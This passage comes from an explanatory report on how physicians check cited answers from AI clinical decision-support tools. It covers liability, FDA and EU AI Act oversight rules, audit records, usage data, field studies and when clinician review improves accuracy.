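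The federation accepts that nobody may be able to trace how a complex model reached its answer, but it still expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation. If she says that a retrieval system relied on the papers it cited, she may be wrong, because models sometimes cite papers that had no effect on the answer. She can more reliably explain why the diagnosis fits the patient.

### Blame without the means to check

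The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Ashoo has a similar worry about the federation's rule. He thinks it made sense in 2024, when AI looked like one more tool that doctors could check. Studies have since found that clinicians miss many of a model's errors, though much of the current approach to safety assumes they will catch them. A board may discipline a doctor for missing an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed.

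The best reply is that visible evidence lets her check the answer. The strength of this reply depends on the error. If PULSE cites a review for a figure that isn't in it, she can find out in about a minute, and it seems fair to expect her to if the figure matters. If PULSE ranks cancer first although the man's chart shows normal calcium on admission, it also seems fair to expect her to doubt the ranking, provided she had time to think about it. But she can't see that PULSE never searched for immobilisation. She might still have thought of it herself, and a board could ask why she didn't, but the designer is responsible for the missing search.

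References can also make unfair blame look fair. After a bad outcome, it is easy to show that the evidence was on the clinician's screen and harder to show that she had only 90 seconds to read it. Di Palma and colleagues argue that the clinician isn't solely responsible, because purchasing, configuration, version management and training also affect the consultation. The federation partly agrees. Although the boards regulate only physicians, the federation wants hospitals that choose AI tools to give physicians training and reports on how the tools perform, and it wants developers to build tools that boards can audit.

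### What US developers have to show

Visible evidence can also keep a product outside medical device regulation in the US. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

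1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations to her.
4. Its purpose is to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

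A system that retrieves literature for a diagnosis could plausibly meet all four criteria. The agency's examples of software it doesn't intend to regulate include a program that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers. Another example uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a differential diagnosis, which a professional then reviews and finalises.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers provide:

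- the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs as input, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language account of how it reaches its recommendations, with the data behind it and the results of any clinical validation
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input

The agency also warns against information overload and wants the details that matter most to the decision to come first. One of its examples is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs. The developer explains how it selected the clinical studies, identifies the full report of each study and summarises the study's strength, for instance by giving the number of patients and whether they were randomised. That would help a lot with level 2 review, since the doctor could see at once which patients a figure describes. The agency's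 recommendations help less with level 3, because they don't include showing the diagnoses that the software dropped or the papers that count against its first choice.

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the previous guidance placed this limit under the third condition, and FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the new guidance doesn't address.

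The woman with the headache shows why the missing definition matters. She was losing the sight in one eye within hours, so her doctor's decision was urgent in any ordinary sense. But the condition concerns the developer's intended use, so a general literature search tool could apparently stay outside device regulation even though doctors use it for decisions like this one.

The condition also concerns whether the professional *can* review the basis, so a product could meet it even if no doctor ever opened a source. FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Such a test could show that doctors find and understand the evidence when asked, but not that they look for it when they are busy. Because FDA doesn't review a product as a device if it meets all four conditions, the doctor's review has to partly replace the agency's.

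### What the EU requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has an article on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

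Awareness is a modest goal, since the physicians in Qazi's trial all had AI training and those who received flawed advice still did worse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers turning the article into a checklist, with items such as "the overseer has had adequate training" and "there is a stop button". It warns that a provider could tick every item without making the oversight effective. For a retrieval system, a similar item might be "every statement has a link".

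Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide from a compliance vendor, says Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer to requiring real review, but it covers who oversees the system, not whether they looked at a particular answer.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the start date for AI in products such as medical devices at 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

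The rules could also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later, as Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes. Parliament and the member states decided against this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the proposal was part of a wider revision of the device laws, and Parliament is due to vote on simplifying those laws in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

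Prof. Valmed, the system in the ALLIANCE trial, is already a certified device. In April 2025, VDE, a German technical association that had worked with the company, announced that Prof. Valmed was the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive a European class IIb certificate (VDE, 2025). *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* (heise online) describes class IIb as medium to high risk. European law regulates Prof. Valmed as a device even though it answers from a database of validated sources and gives references. In the US, a similar product might avoid device regulation partly because it shows its sources. European patients therefore get an outside assessment of the product that American patients may not, though certification doesn't guarantee useful citations.

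| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Must someone review each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB policy | Physician | Apply her own judgement, have a reason and record how she used the output | Yes, but the policy isn't binding |
| FDA's fourth condition | Developer | Make it possible to review the basis | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Make it possible to oversee the system | No |
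| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Hospital or other user | Assign competent, trained people with authority | Not explicitly |

### When cited advice counts for or against a doctor

A board can discipline a physician for poor practice even if nobody was harmed. In a negligence suit, where citations could help either side, the patient generally has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused an injury.

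Suppose the doctor accepts PULSE's diagnosis of cancer, and the man has weeks of scans and a lung biopsy that he didn't need. She can argue that published research supported her, but his lawyer can open the same links. If one of the six abstracts recommends measuring PTHrP before looking for a tumour, the lawyer will ask why she didn't do that. If the model had given no sources, she could have said that she had no way of knowing, but PULSE gave her a link to the advice she needed.

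Suppose that PULSE is right and she rejects its answer. The record shows that she saw the correct diagnosis, with references, and decided against it. If she wrote that his calcium had risen while he lay in bed and that she wanted a PTHrP result first, she has a defence that another doctor can assess. If she left the field empty, she would be much worse off, even if she had the same reason in mind.

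In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might see such choices by asking about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care made the physician seem more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not have a similar effect. If real juries reason the same way, doctors are legally safest when they agree with the system whenever it recommends what most doctors would do. This could be a problem with a rare disease, because the usual diagnosis is then wrong. The experiment tested treatment decisions, not diagnosis with cited sources, so it is only limited evidence of how jurors would judge a diagnosis.

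In Europe, if a system causes harm, it will probably also matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the provider's instructions, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A provider could take advantage of this by telling doctors to "verify all sources before use". Hardly anyone could do that in two or three minutes per question, so the instruction would protect the provider more than the patient.

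### A record somebody could use

Most of these disputes turn on what the doctor knew and thought at the time. A chart that says "AI consulted, sources reviewed" settles almost none of them. Here is what a fuller record might hold for the man with high calcium, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry | What it could settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The full case as sent, including the normal calcium on admission | Whether the model had the fact that mattered |
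| Version | The model, the search software and the date | Whether running the case again would test the same system |
| Passages retrieved | The text of all 200 abstracts, with the six on her screen marked | Whether evidence for immobilisation existed, and whether she could see it |
| Passages opened | One review of cancer, open for 40 seconds before she decided | Which links she followed, and when |
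| View before | Cancer 60%, myeloma 20% | Whether the answer changed her mind |
| View after | Immobilisation 55%, cancer 35% | How far she moved, and in which direction |
| Reason | "Calcium rose in bed. PTHrP first, then follow up nodule." | Whether she weighed the evidence against this patient |

Software can fill in the first four rows automatically. It should store the abstracts themselves, not just links, because web pages change. It also has to distinguish the abstracts it retrieved from those it displayed. Otherwise a lawyer could hold the doctor responsible for 194 abstracts she never saw.

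The doctor fills in the last three rows, and she has to enter her first view before she sees the system's answer. It makes sense to ask for a reason whether or not she agrees with the system, because doctors in a hurry will have one more motive to agree if they have to type a reason only when they disagree.

Writing even three short entries for every query would be too much. Di Palma and colleagues propose a threshold for deciding what to tell the patient that would also work for deciding what to record. They count AI's influence as material when its output becomes a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to set the urgency or follow-up of care. PULSE's answer about the man's calcium clearly meets that threshold, while checking the spelling of a syndrome doesn't.

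Two proposals from 2026 would make parts of this record more reliable. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supervises AI agents as they arrange care, such as a hospital patient's move to a nursing facility. The system doesn't give clinical advice, but much of its record-keeping would suit diagnosis. Every claim must have a pointer to its source, with a time, a measure of uncertainty and any conflicting evidence. Another program checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it goes ahead, and the system stores the evidence, the alternatives considered and the verdict.

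To reveal later tampering, ClinGuard uses cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In simplified form, the hash of record *n* is

$$h_n = H(r_n,\, h_{n-1})$$

where $r_n$ is the content of the record, $h_{n-1}$ is the hash of the one before it and $H$ is the function that calculates the code. Suppose the doctor's record is number 12, and after the patient complains, someone changes her first diagnosis from cancer to immobilisation. The hash of record 12 is now different, so it no longer matches the copy inside record 13, and anyone who recalculates the chain can see that something has changed.

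Wu and colleagues describe the ledger as providing tamper evidence, which doesn't by itself stop someone with privileged access from removing entries from the end of the chain. Because the hospital holds the ledger and may be sued alongside the doctor, it would be sensible to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outside party. Wu and colleagues have run ClinGuard only on past patient records, as a proof of concept. A pointer to a source also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim.

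Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, argue that clinical AI confuses the evidence about a patient with what the system believes about them. Evidence, in their scheme, goes into a permanent ledger. Nobody edits an entry, and a correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one. The system stores its belief separately, as a probability:

$$b_\tau(x_t) = P(x_t \mid E_{\le\tau},\, A_{\le\tau})$$

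Here $x_t$ is the patient's true condition at time *t*, while $E_{\le\tau}$ and $A_{\le\tau}$ are the evidence and the treatment information available to the system by time *τ*. The times *t* and *τ* can differ. If a nurse draws blood on Monday and the PTHrP result arrives on Thursday, the system's estimate on Thursday of the man's condition on Monday may be quite different from the estimate it made on Monday.

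The same separation would be useful for the doctor's own views. On Monday she might reasonably have thought cancer 60% likely. By Thursday that looks like a mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the finished chart may judge her by a result she didn't have yet. A timestamped record of her view, beside the evidence available then, protects her from this. It also counts against her if the decisive fact was already available on Monday, as the normal calcium on admission was.

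Pissarra and Souza present an argument but no results, and they work for MyndwareMed, a company that builds this kind of system. They say its evidence ledger is in use and the part that stores beliefs is still in development. Their scheme and ClinGuard are mainly about what information a system had and what it did. For diagnosis, the clinician's view before she saw the system's answer matters just as much, because without it nobody can tell whether she reached her own conclusion from the evidence or adopted the system's.

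### Why a log of sources doesn't prove that anyone read them

The log for the man with high calcium shows that the doctor had a review open for 40 seconds, but she may not have read the relevant paragraph in that time. Software can record that it retrieved a passage, displayed it and opened it when she clicked. It can't record whether she read or understood the passage, or whether it affected her decision. The times of the click and the signature matter because a click made after she signed the diagnosis would not be evidence that the passage informed it.

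The absence of a click also doesn't prove that a doctor ignored the evidence. A doctor who treats giant cell arteritis every month may already know the study, or the system may quote the key sentence on the screen, so she doesn't need to open the link. In the log, she would look careless compared with a colleague who opened all six links without reading any of the sources.

Doctors would also change their behavior once they knew that lawyers and medical boards might read the log. A doctor worried about being sued would soon learn to open six tabs every time, since it takes only a few seconds. Others might avoid opening sources because they think it safer not to have seen the abstract recommending a PTHrP test. Both habits would make the log less informative, and the second could harm patients.

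A written reason is better evidence of judgement, especially if it mentions something about the patient that the system's answer left out. "Calcium normal on admission" suggests that the doctor went back to the chart, while "consistent with the literature" could be written about any answer. Language models already draft clinical notes, though, and could easily draft this reason too. FSMB requires physicians to review records that AI helps to write, but nobody can tell from the finished note whether the physician did. If the model that proposed cancer also wrote the doctor's reason for accepting it, the record would contain the model's argument twice, the second time under the doctor's name. The reason field should therefore start empty, and the record should show who or what filled it in.

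## Does careful checking survive daily practice and long use?

In trials, clinicians work through a few written cases and know that researchers will score their work. In daily practice, they ask the model dozens of questions a month, often with patients waiting. After a year or two of mostly good answers, they may no longer expect a bad one. Hardly any studies have followed clinicians for that long.

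### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

The largest body of usage data comes from OpenEvidence. *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, *JAMA*, October 2026) covers 952,008 US clinicians and 271 million questions. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about 90% of users returned the following month, according to *OpenEvidence*. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that the average active user went from 18 questions a month to almost 40.

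A language model sorted 38.8 million of physicians' questions by purpose and classed 13.9% as diagnosis, 33.1% as treatment and management, and 14.1% as drugs. If these shares hold for all 172.1 million questions from physicians, about 24 million were about diagnosis. Some of the treatment questions depend on a diagnosis that nobody has checked. A doctor who asks for the right steroid dose in giant cell arteritis has already decided that the patient has it, and the references she gets will be about steroids rather than whether the diagnosis is correct.

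Nonalgorithmic reports that 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions, depending on the specialty, were about specialties other than their own. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author, treats this as one of the study's two main findings in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. It matters because the review depends mostly on what the clinician already knows. A rheumatologist who reads that 4% of patients with giant cell arteritis have normal blood tests knows roughly what the figure should be, and that it comes from people who had a biopsy. A dermatologist can open the same link and confirm the 4%, which completes level 1, but is less likely to notice at level 2 that the model has reversed the percentage. Nonalgorithmic notes that a consultation helps most on questions outside one's specialty, where a wrong answer is also hardest to recognise.

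The top of that range probably overstates the problem. It is the figure for emergency medicine, whose doctors treat heart attacks and strokes every week. If a question about a stroke counts as neurology, an emergency physician can ask it "outside her field" and still know a good deal about the subject.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Those ties would be more troubling if the study had judged the quality of the answers, but it only describes use. It doesn't show how many answers were right or whether any patient did better. In the accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that citing a source doesn't validate an answer. They concluded that clinicians need to get better at understanding, evaluating and applying evidence more than they need easier access to it.

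### How often do clinicians open the sources?

There appears to be no public figure for how often clinicians open the citations under an AI answer. This is a serious gap because that figure would be the most direct measure of review. Surveys record only what clinicians say they do, and accuracy depends on many things besides checking. A doctor who hasn't opened a source usually hasn't reviewed it, but she may also open a source without reading it, so the share of sources opened is roughly an upper limit on checking. The figure would be especially useful if tracked over time. A drop from a third of sources in a doctor's first month to 2% in her twentieth, for example, would show that her checking had faded.

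Vendors could collect this easily. *Segmenting Clinicians’ Usage Patterns of a Digital Health Tool in Resource-Limited Settings* describes 12 months of click data from UpToDate, in which each click has a clinician's anonymous identifier, a time stamp and a label for the action.

The closest available data concern searches by librarians. *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches* (Ostapyk, Askin and colleagues, 2026) tracked which links healthcare staff opened in 344 reference lists they had requested from a library in Winnipeg, Canada. The lists averaged 34 links. Recipients opened no links in 44% of the lists and about one link in eight overall. They opened 38% of the links to UpToDate, which gives ready summaries, but only about 10% of the links to scholarly papers. Among recipients who opened anything, 30% opened at least half of the links when the list had 30 or fewer,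 compared with 7% when it had more.

Clinicians using AI might open links more or less often than the Winnipeg staff did. The Winnipeg staff had asked for literature, so they were presumably more interested in papers than a doctor who wants a quick answer. But their lists included many abstracts, which they could read without clicking, and Ostapyk and colleagues excluded clicks from the university campus, some of which may have been genuine. An AI answer also ties each link to a particular claim, which gives the doctor a more specific reason to open it.

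After opening a paper, a clinician still has to appraise it. In *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms*, a survey of 124 providers at one academic centre, only a third said they carried out traditional critical appraisal, and many judged a resource by its reputation. Relying on reputation is fairly sensible for a reference work with editors, but it works less well for an AI answer, because a journal's good reputation supports the paper it published and not the model's summary of that paper.

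Conscientious doctors also have a reason to stop checking. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standardised prompts. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, or about one citation in 1,660. A doctor who opened one citation for each question, at the average physician's rate of 37 questions a month, would go almost four years between such errors. She might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the answers, and audits of other systems have found that kind of error to be much more common. Opening a link only to confirm that the paper exists almost never reveals a mistake, so a doctor who does this may lose the habit of checking that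 she needs for level 2.

### Eight sources in a fifteen-minute consultation

Even if doctors never lost the habit of checking, they would not have time to open most sources. Suppose an answer cites eight sources, each takes two minutes to check, and the consultation lasts 15 minutes. Checking all eight would take 16 minutes, longer than the whole consultation. Lotan and colleagues counted an average of 33 citations per prompt, which would take 66 minutes to check at the same rate.

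Suppose the history, examination and note take 12 minutes. That leaves three minutes, in line with Hou and colleagues' estimate of the time a clinician can spare. The times below are also illustrative, except the last, which is the average cited earlier for answering a question from MEDLINE.

| Check | Time | Does it fit in three minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sentence the system quotes for its main claim | 15 seconds | Yes |
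| Look in the chart for a fact that counts against the answer | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Open one abstract and see which patients the figure covers | 2 minutes | Yes, for one source |
| Ask the system about the second diagnosis and read an abstract on it | 3 minutes | Only if she skips the rest |
| Open all eight abstracts | 16 minutes | No |
| Search MEDLINE for papers that the system missed | 30 minutes | No |

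The first three take 2 minutes 45 seconds, so she could do all of them. The tool frees up part of that time. In ALLIANCE, physicians using Prof. Valmed finished each case 112 seconds sooner than those using conventional resources, which is nearly enough time for one abstract.

Ashoo asks "who has the time" for the third level of review. Nobody does if it means rebuilding the whole argument from the papers, but the second check in the table is also part of level 3, and it is one of the quickest. For the man with the broken pelvis, it would turn up the normal calcium on admission. The doctor still has to think of looking at that blood test, and she is less likely to do so outside her own field.

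The average physician's 37 questions a month would take about ten hours to check at eight sources per answer, which is not feasible. Checking one well-chosen abstract per question would take about 75 minutes, which is more manageable. Neither approach would detect papers that the system failed to retrieve, so somebody with more time, such as the developer or a hospital librarian, has to test for those before the tool is used in the clinic.

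### What clinicians in Nairobi did with the advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but aren't physicians. After writing notes on a patient, clinicians could press a button to send them to GPT-4o, which returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. The study shows what busy clinicians did with a model's advice on real patients, but it can't show whether they would have checked references, because the system did not retrieve documents.

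A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these outputs from July to September 2024 and found hallucinated content in 50 (3.4%). In one, the model had expanded "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The most common problems with these were an unsuitable drug and the omission of a critical diagnosis, both of which a clinician could miss by checking only for false statements.

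In 62% of the consultations, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared at least partly in the final notes. When the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led to a full or partial correction in 118 cases, but in another 362 the clinician carried on despite helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

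At face value, that means clinicians preferred bad advice to good. A likelier explanation is that they mostly kept to what they had already written. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, for example where the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept her plan would count as having followed harmful advice. To count as having followed beneficial advice, she had to change her plan. So the gap may mainly reflect how rarely clinicians revise a decision, rather than how badly they judge advice. (The audit covered only the 37 major concerns, and the other 78 could be different.)

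On this reading, overreliance and underreliance in these clinics had the same cause. Writing the notes first did not protect the clinician when the model's answer matched her mistake, and it may have made her less willing to consider a correct answer from it.

Long use can also make clinicians more dismissive. By September, seven of the 16 clinics were using the tool in over 60% of consultations. Yet in a parallel study, clinicians said they had lost confidence in it when its advice didn't suit their setting, for instance when it suggested a drug that was unavailable. After a few useless suggestions, they may have ignored the tool when its advice mattered. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had led to an adverse patient outcome. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the tool improved or worsened care, but a controlled trial is under way in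 Kenya.

### Does skill fade?

Checking takes knowledge, and clinicians may lose some of it if a machine does part of their work for long enough. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced such a tool and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

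The measured decline in performance may not reflect a loss of skill. The comparison was observational, and the centres' workload rose sharply over the same period, so doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker and searched less hard when there wasn't one. If so, a few weeks without the tool might restore their detection rate, but the study did not test this.

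Applying the colonoscopy result to retrieved evidence is extrapolation, because the colonoscopy tool takes over part of the looking, whereas a system like PULSE takes over searching, selecting and summarising. If doctors using such a system lost skill in the same way, they would get worse at choosing search terms and at telling which of several studies fits a patient. Nobody seems to have measured either skill in clinicians who use these systems.

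A brain-imaging study from University College London offers a possible mechanism. According to a summary by Nonalgorithmic, Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues (2026) scanned 36 young adults who had just seen sets of pictures. A cue then told them to remember the pictures for a test, forget them because there would be no test, or offload them because the test would come with a reminder. A computer model trained to distinguish remembering from forgetting in the scans classified 76% of the offload moments as forgetting. When people had to remember the pictures, their brains kept a detectable trace of them until the test, but the trace faded beyond detection when they could rely on a reminder.

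Scarampi and colleagues regard this as a sensible use of limited memory and say any long-term effect is unknown. The study concerned memory for pictures people had just seen, not medical knowledge built up over years. A little activity remained after the offload cue, and the researchers suggest that people may have kept some trace to check whether the reminder was accurate. A doctor who retains nothing about giant cell arteritis, because they expect the tool always to be there, cannot use their own knowledge to check its next answer.

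The concern is greatest for doctors who are still learning. Physicians in the first ten years after graduation used OpenEvidence about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows nearly twice as much. The endoscopists in Poland were experienced, so their results are weak evidence about people who have used AI since medical school. The *JAMA* usage figures don't show any loss of skill either. Young doctors have more to look up, and Gesund.at reports that the researchers attribute young doctors' heavy use partly to familiarity with digital tools.

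### Could reading the sources teach?

The *JAMA* editorial leaves open whether these summaries reinforce young doctors' learning or cut short the effort that builds clinical reasoning. The case for learning is stronger than the worry about lost skills suggests. Clinicians used to leave about 60% of their questions unanswered, so a summary more often replaces no answer at all than an hour with the original papers. A resident who gets a cited answer about high calcium after long bed rest has probably learned something she would otherwise have missed, and having the patient in front of her gives her a reason to remember it.

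A physician should learn more from reading the sources than from the answer. An abstract shows which patients the researchers studied and how many, and over time she would get better at judging which kinds of study deserve trust. At one abstract per question, the average physician would read about 445 a year.

Ben Long, a doctor in Mississippi who calls himself an AI sceptic, told The New York Times that AI "forces you to think more deeply about your own thinking". Reassured by OpenEvidence's reliance on peer-reviewed literature, he first used it to look up facts, but its role has grown and he now calls it "a consultant, a thought partner". He may well be thinking harder, but his own impression is weak evidence of that, and physicians in trials have often felt more confident without being right more often.

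A trial with residents could test both possibilities. One group would see each answer immediately, with its references. The other would write their own one-line answer and read one cited abstract before the system showed its conclusion. Six months later, both groups would diagnose new cases on the same topics without the tool. The researchers would also log how many sources each resident opened every month, and occasionally include a practice case in which the system had misread a study, to see whether residents still noticed.

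## Does a clinician's review still help when the model alone does better?

A clinician who reviews a model's answer can correct a mistake, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. As models make fewer mistakes, that risk grows relative to the benefit. In the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that review will soon do more harm than good in tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. They write that where AI alone is consistently better than people, keeping humans in the loop "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

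### The evidence behind the essay

Part of their case is that AI alone already beats doctors alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists on 302 of them. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's advantage, because the 15.9% appears to be what physicians in the study by McDuff and colleagues scored before any help, and they reached 24.3% with an ordinary search. But o3 is now an old model, so a fairer comparison using a newer one would probably still favour AI.

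The claim that matters more here is about combining the two. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for those with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. The physicians had a better diagnostician on the screen and gained almost nothing from it. (In ALLIANCE and in Everett's trial, physicians using the system scored about as well as the system alone.)

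Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of the four also have money at stake, because Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Their broadest support comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When people were better alone, the combination did better than either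 (*g* = 0.46).

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Almost all of the studies were different, but the result was similar. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that in 52 clinical studies the team rarely did better than both of its members.

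In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, though, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the evidence against human review mostly applies to that arrangement. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI had divided the work, but this finding was exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

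### When review breaks even

Suppose the model is right in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers and repairs a share *d* of its wrong ones. After her review, the share of right answers is

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)\,d$$

Review helps if this is more than *p*, which simplifies to

$$(1-p)\,d > p f$$

A clinician's review improves on the model's accuracy only if she corrects more wrong answers than she changes from right to wrong. Suppose she wrongly overrides 5% of the model's right answers. If the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, she loses 4.5 right answers on average and must correct more than 45% of the ten errors to make up for them. If the model is right in 60 cases, she loses three and has 40 errors to work on, so correcting more than 7.5% is enough. At 95% accuracy she would have to correct more than 95% of the errors, and at 99% even correcting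 all of them wouldn't make up for the answers she loses.

Emanuel made the same point to Chief Healthcare Executive, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time (Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*). A reviewer who corrected all of that AI's errors would still lower overall accuracy if she wrongly overrode more than one in 999 of its correct answers.

A doctor who notices an error but can't find the right diagnosis hasn't corrected it, so *d* is lower than the share of errors she detects. She may still help the patient by ordering another test.

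The condition also explains why, in one set of experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, people improved on the AI's accuracy in one task but not in another. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People with the AI reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, but 90% on the birds, better than either alone. With *p* at 0.73, *d* has to be at least 2.7 times *f* in both tasks. People met this condition on the birds, where they were 81% accurate alone, but not on the reviews, where they were barely better than chance (55%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

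### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition and apply it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The AI was simulated in five of them. Their published counts are detailed enough to calculate *f* and *d*:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Right answers overridden (*f*) | Errors repaired (*d*) | *d* needed to break even |
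|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 81% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 16% | 49% | 82% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 10% | 39% | 42% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 11% | 86% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 5% | 42% | 15% |

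Diagnosis with clinician review was better than the AI alone in the last three studies. These were also the only three in which clinicians alone did at least slightly better than the AI, as we would expect from the meta-analyses.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but that doesn't seem to fit the counts in at least two of them. Clinicians reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, more than in the ulcerative colitis study, where review succeeded. Their review failed because they also overrode a fifth of the AI's correct answers, and the pattern in the bleeding study was similar. Across the four failures, about 95% of the wrong overrides came from clinicians who had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. These clinicians therefore lost more by ignoring good advice than we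 would expect from a dominance trap, which is another reason to doubt that writing down a diagnosis first is enough.

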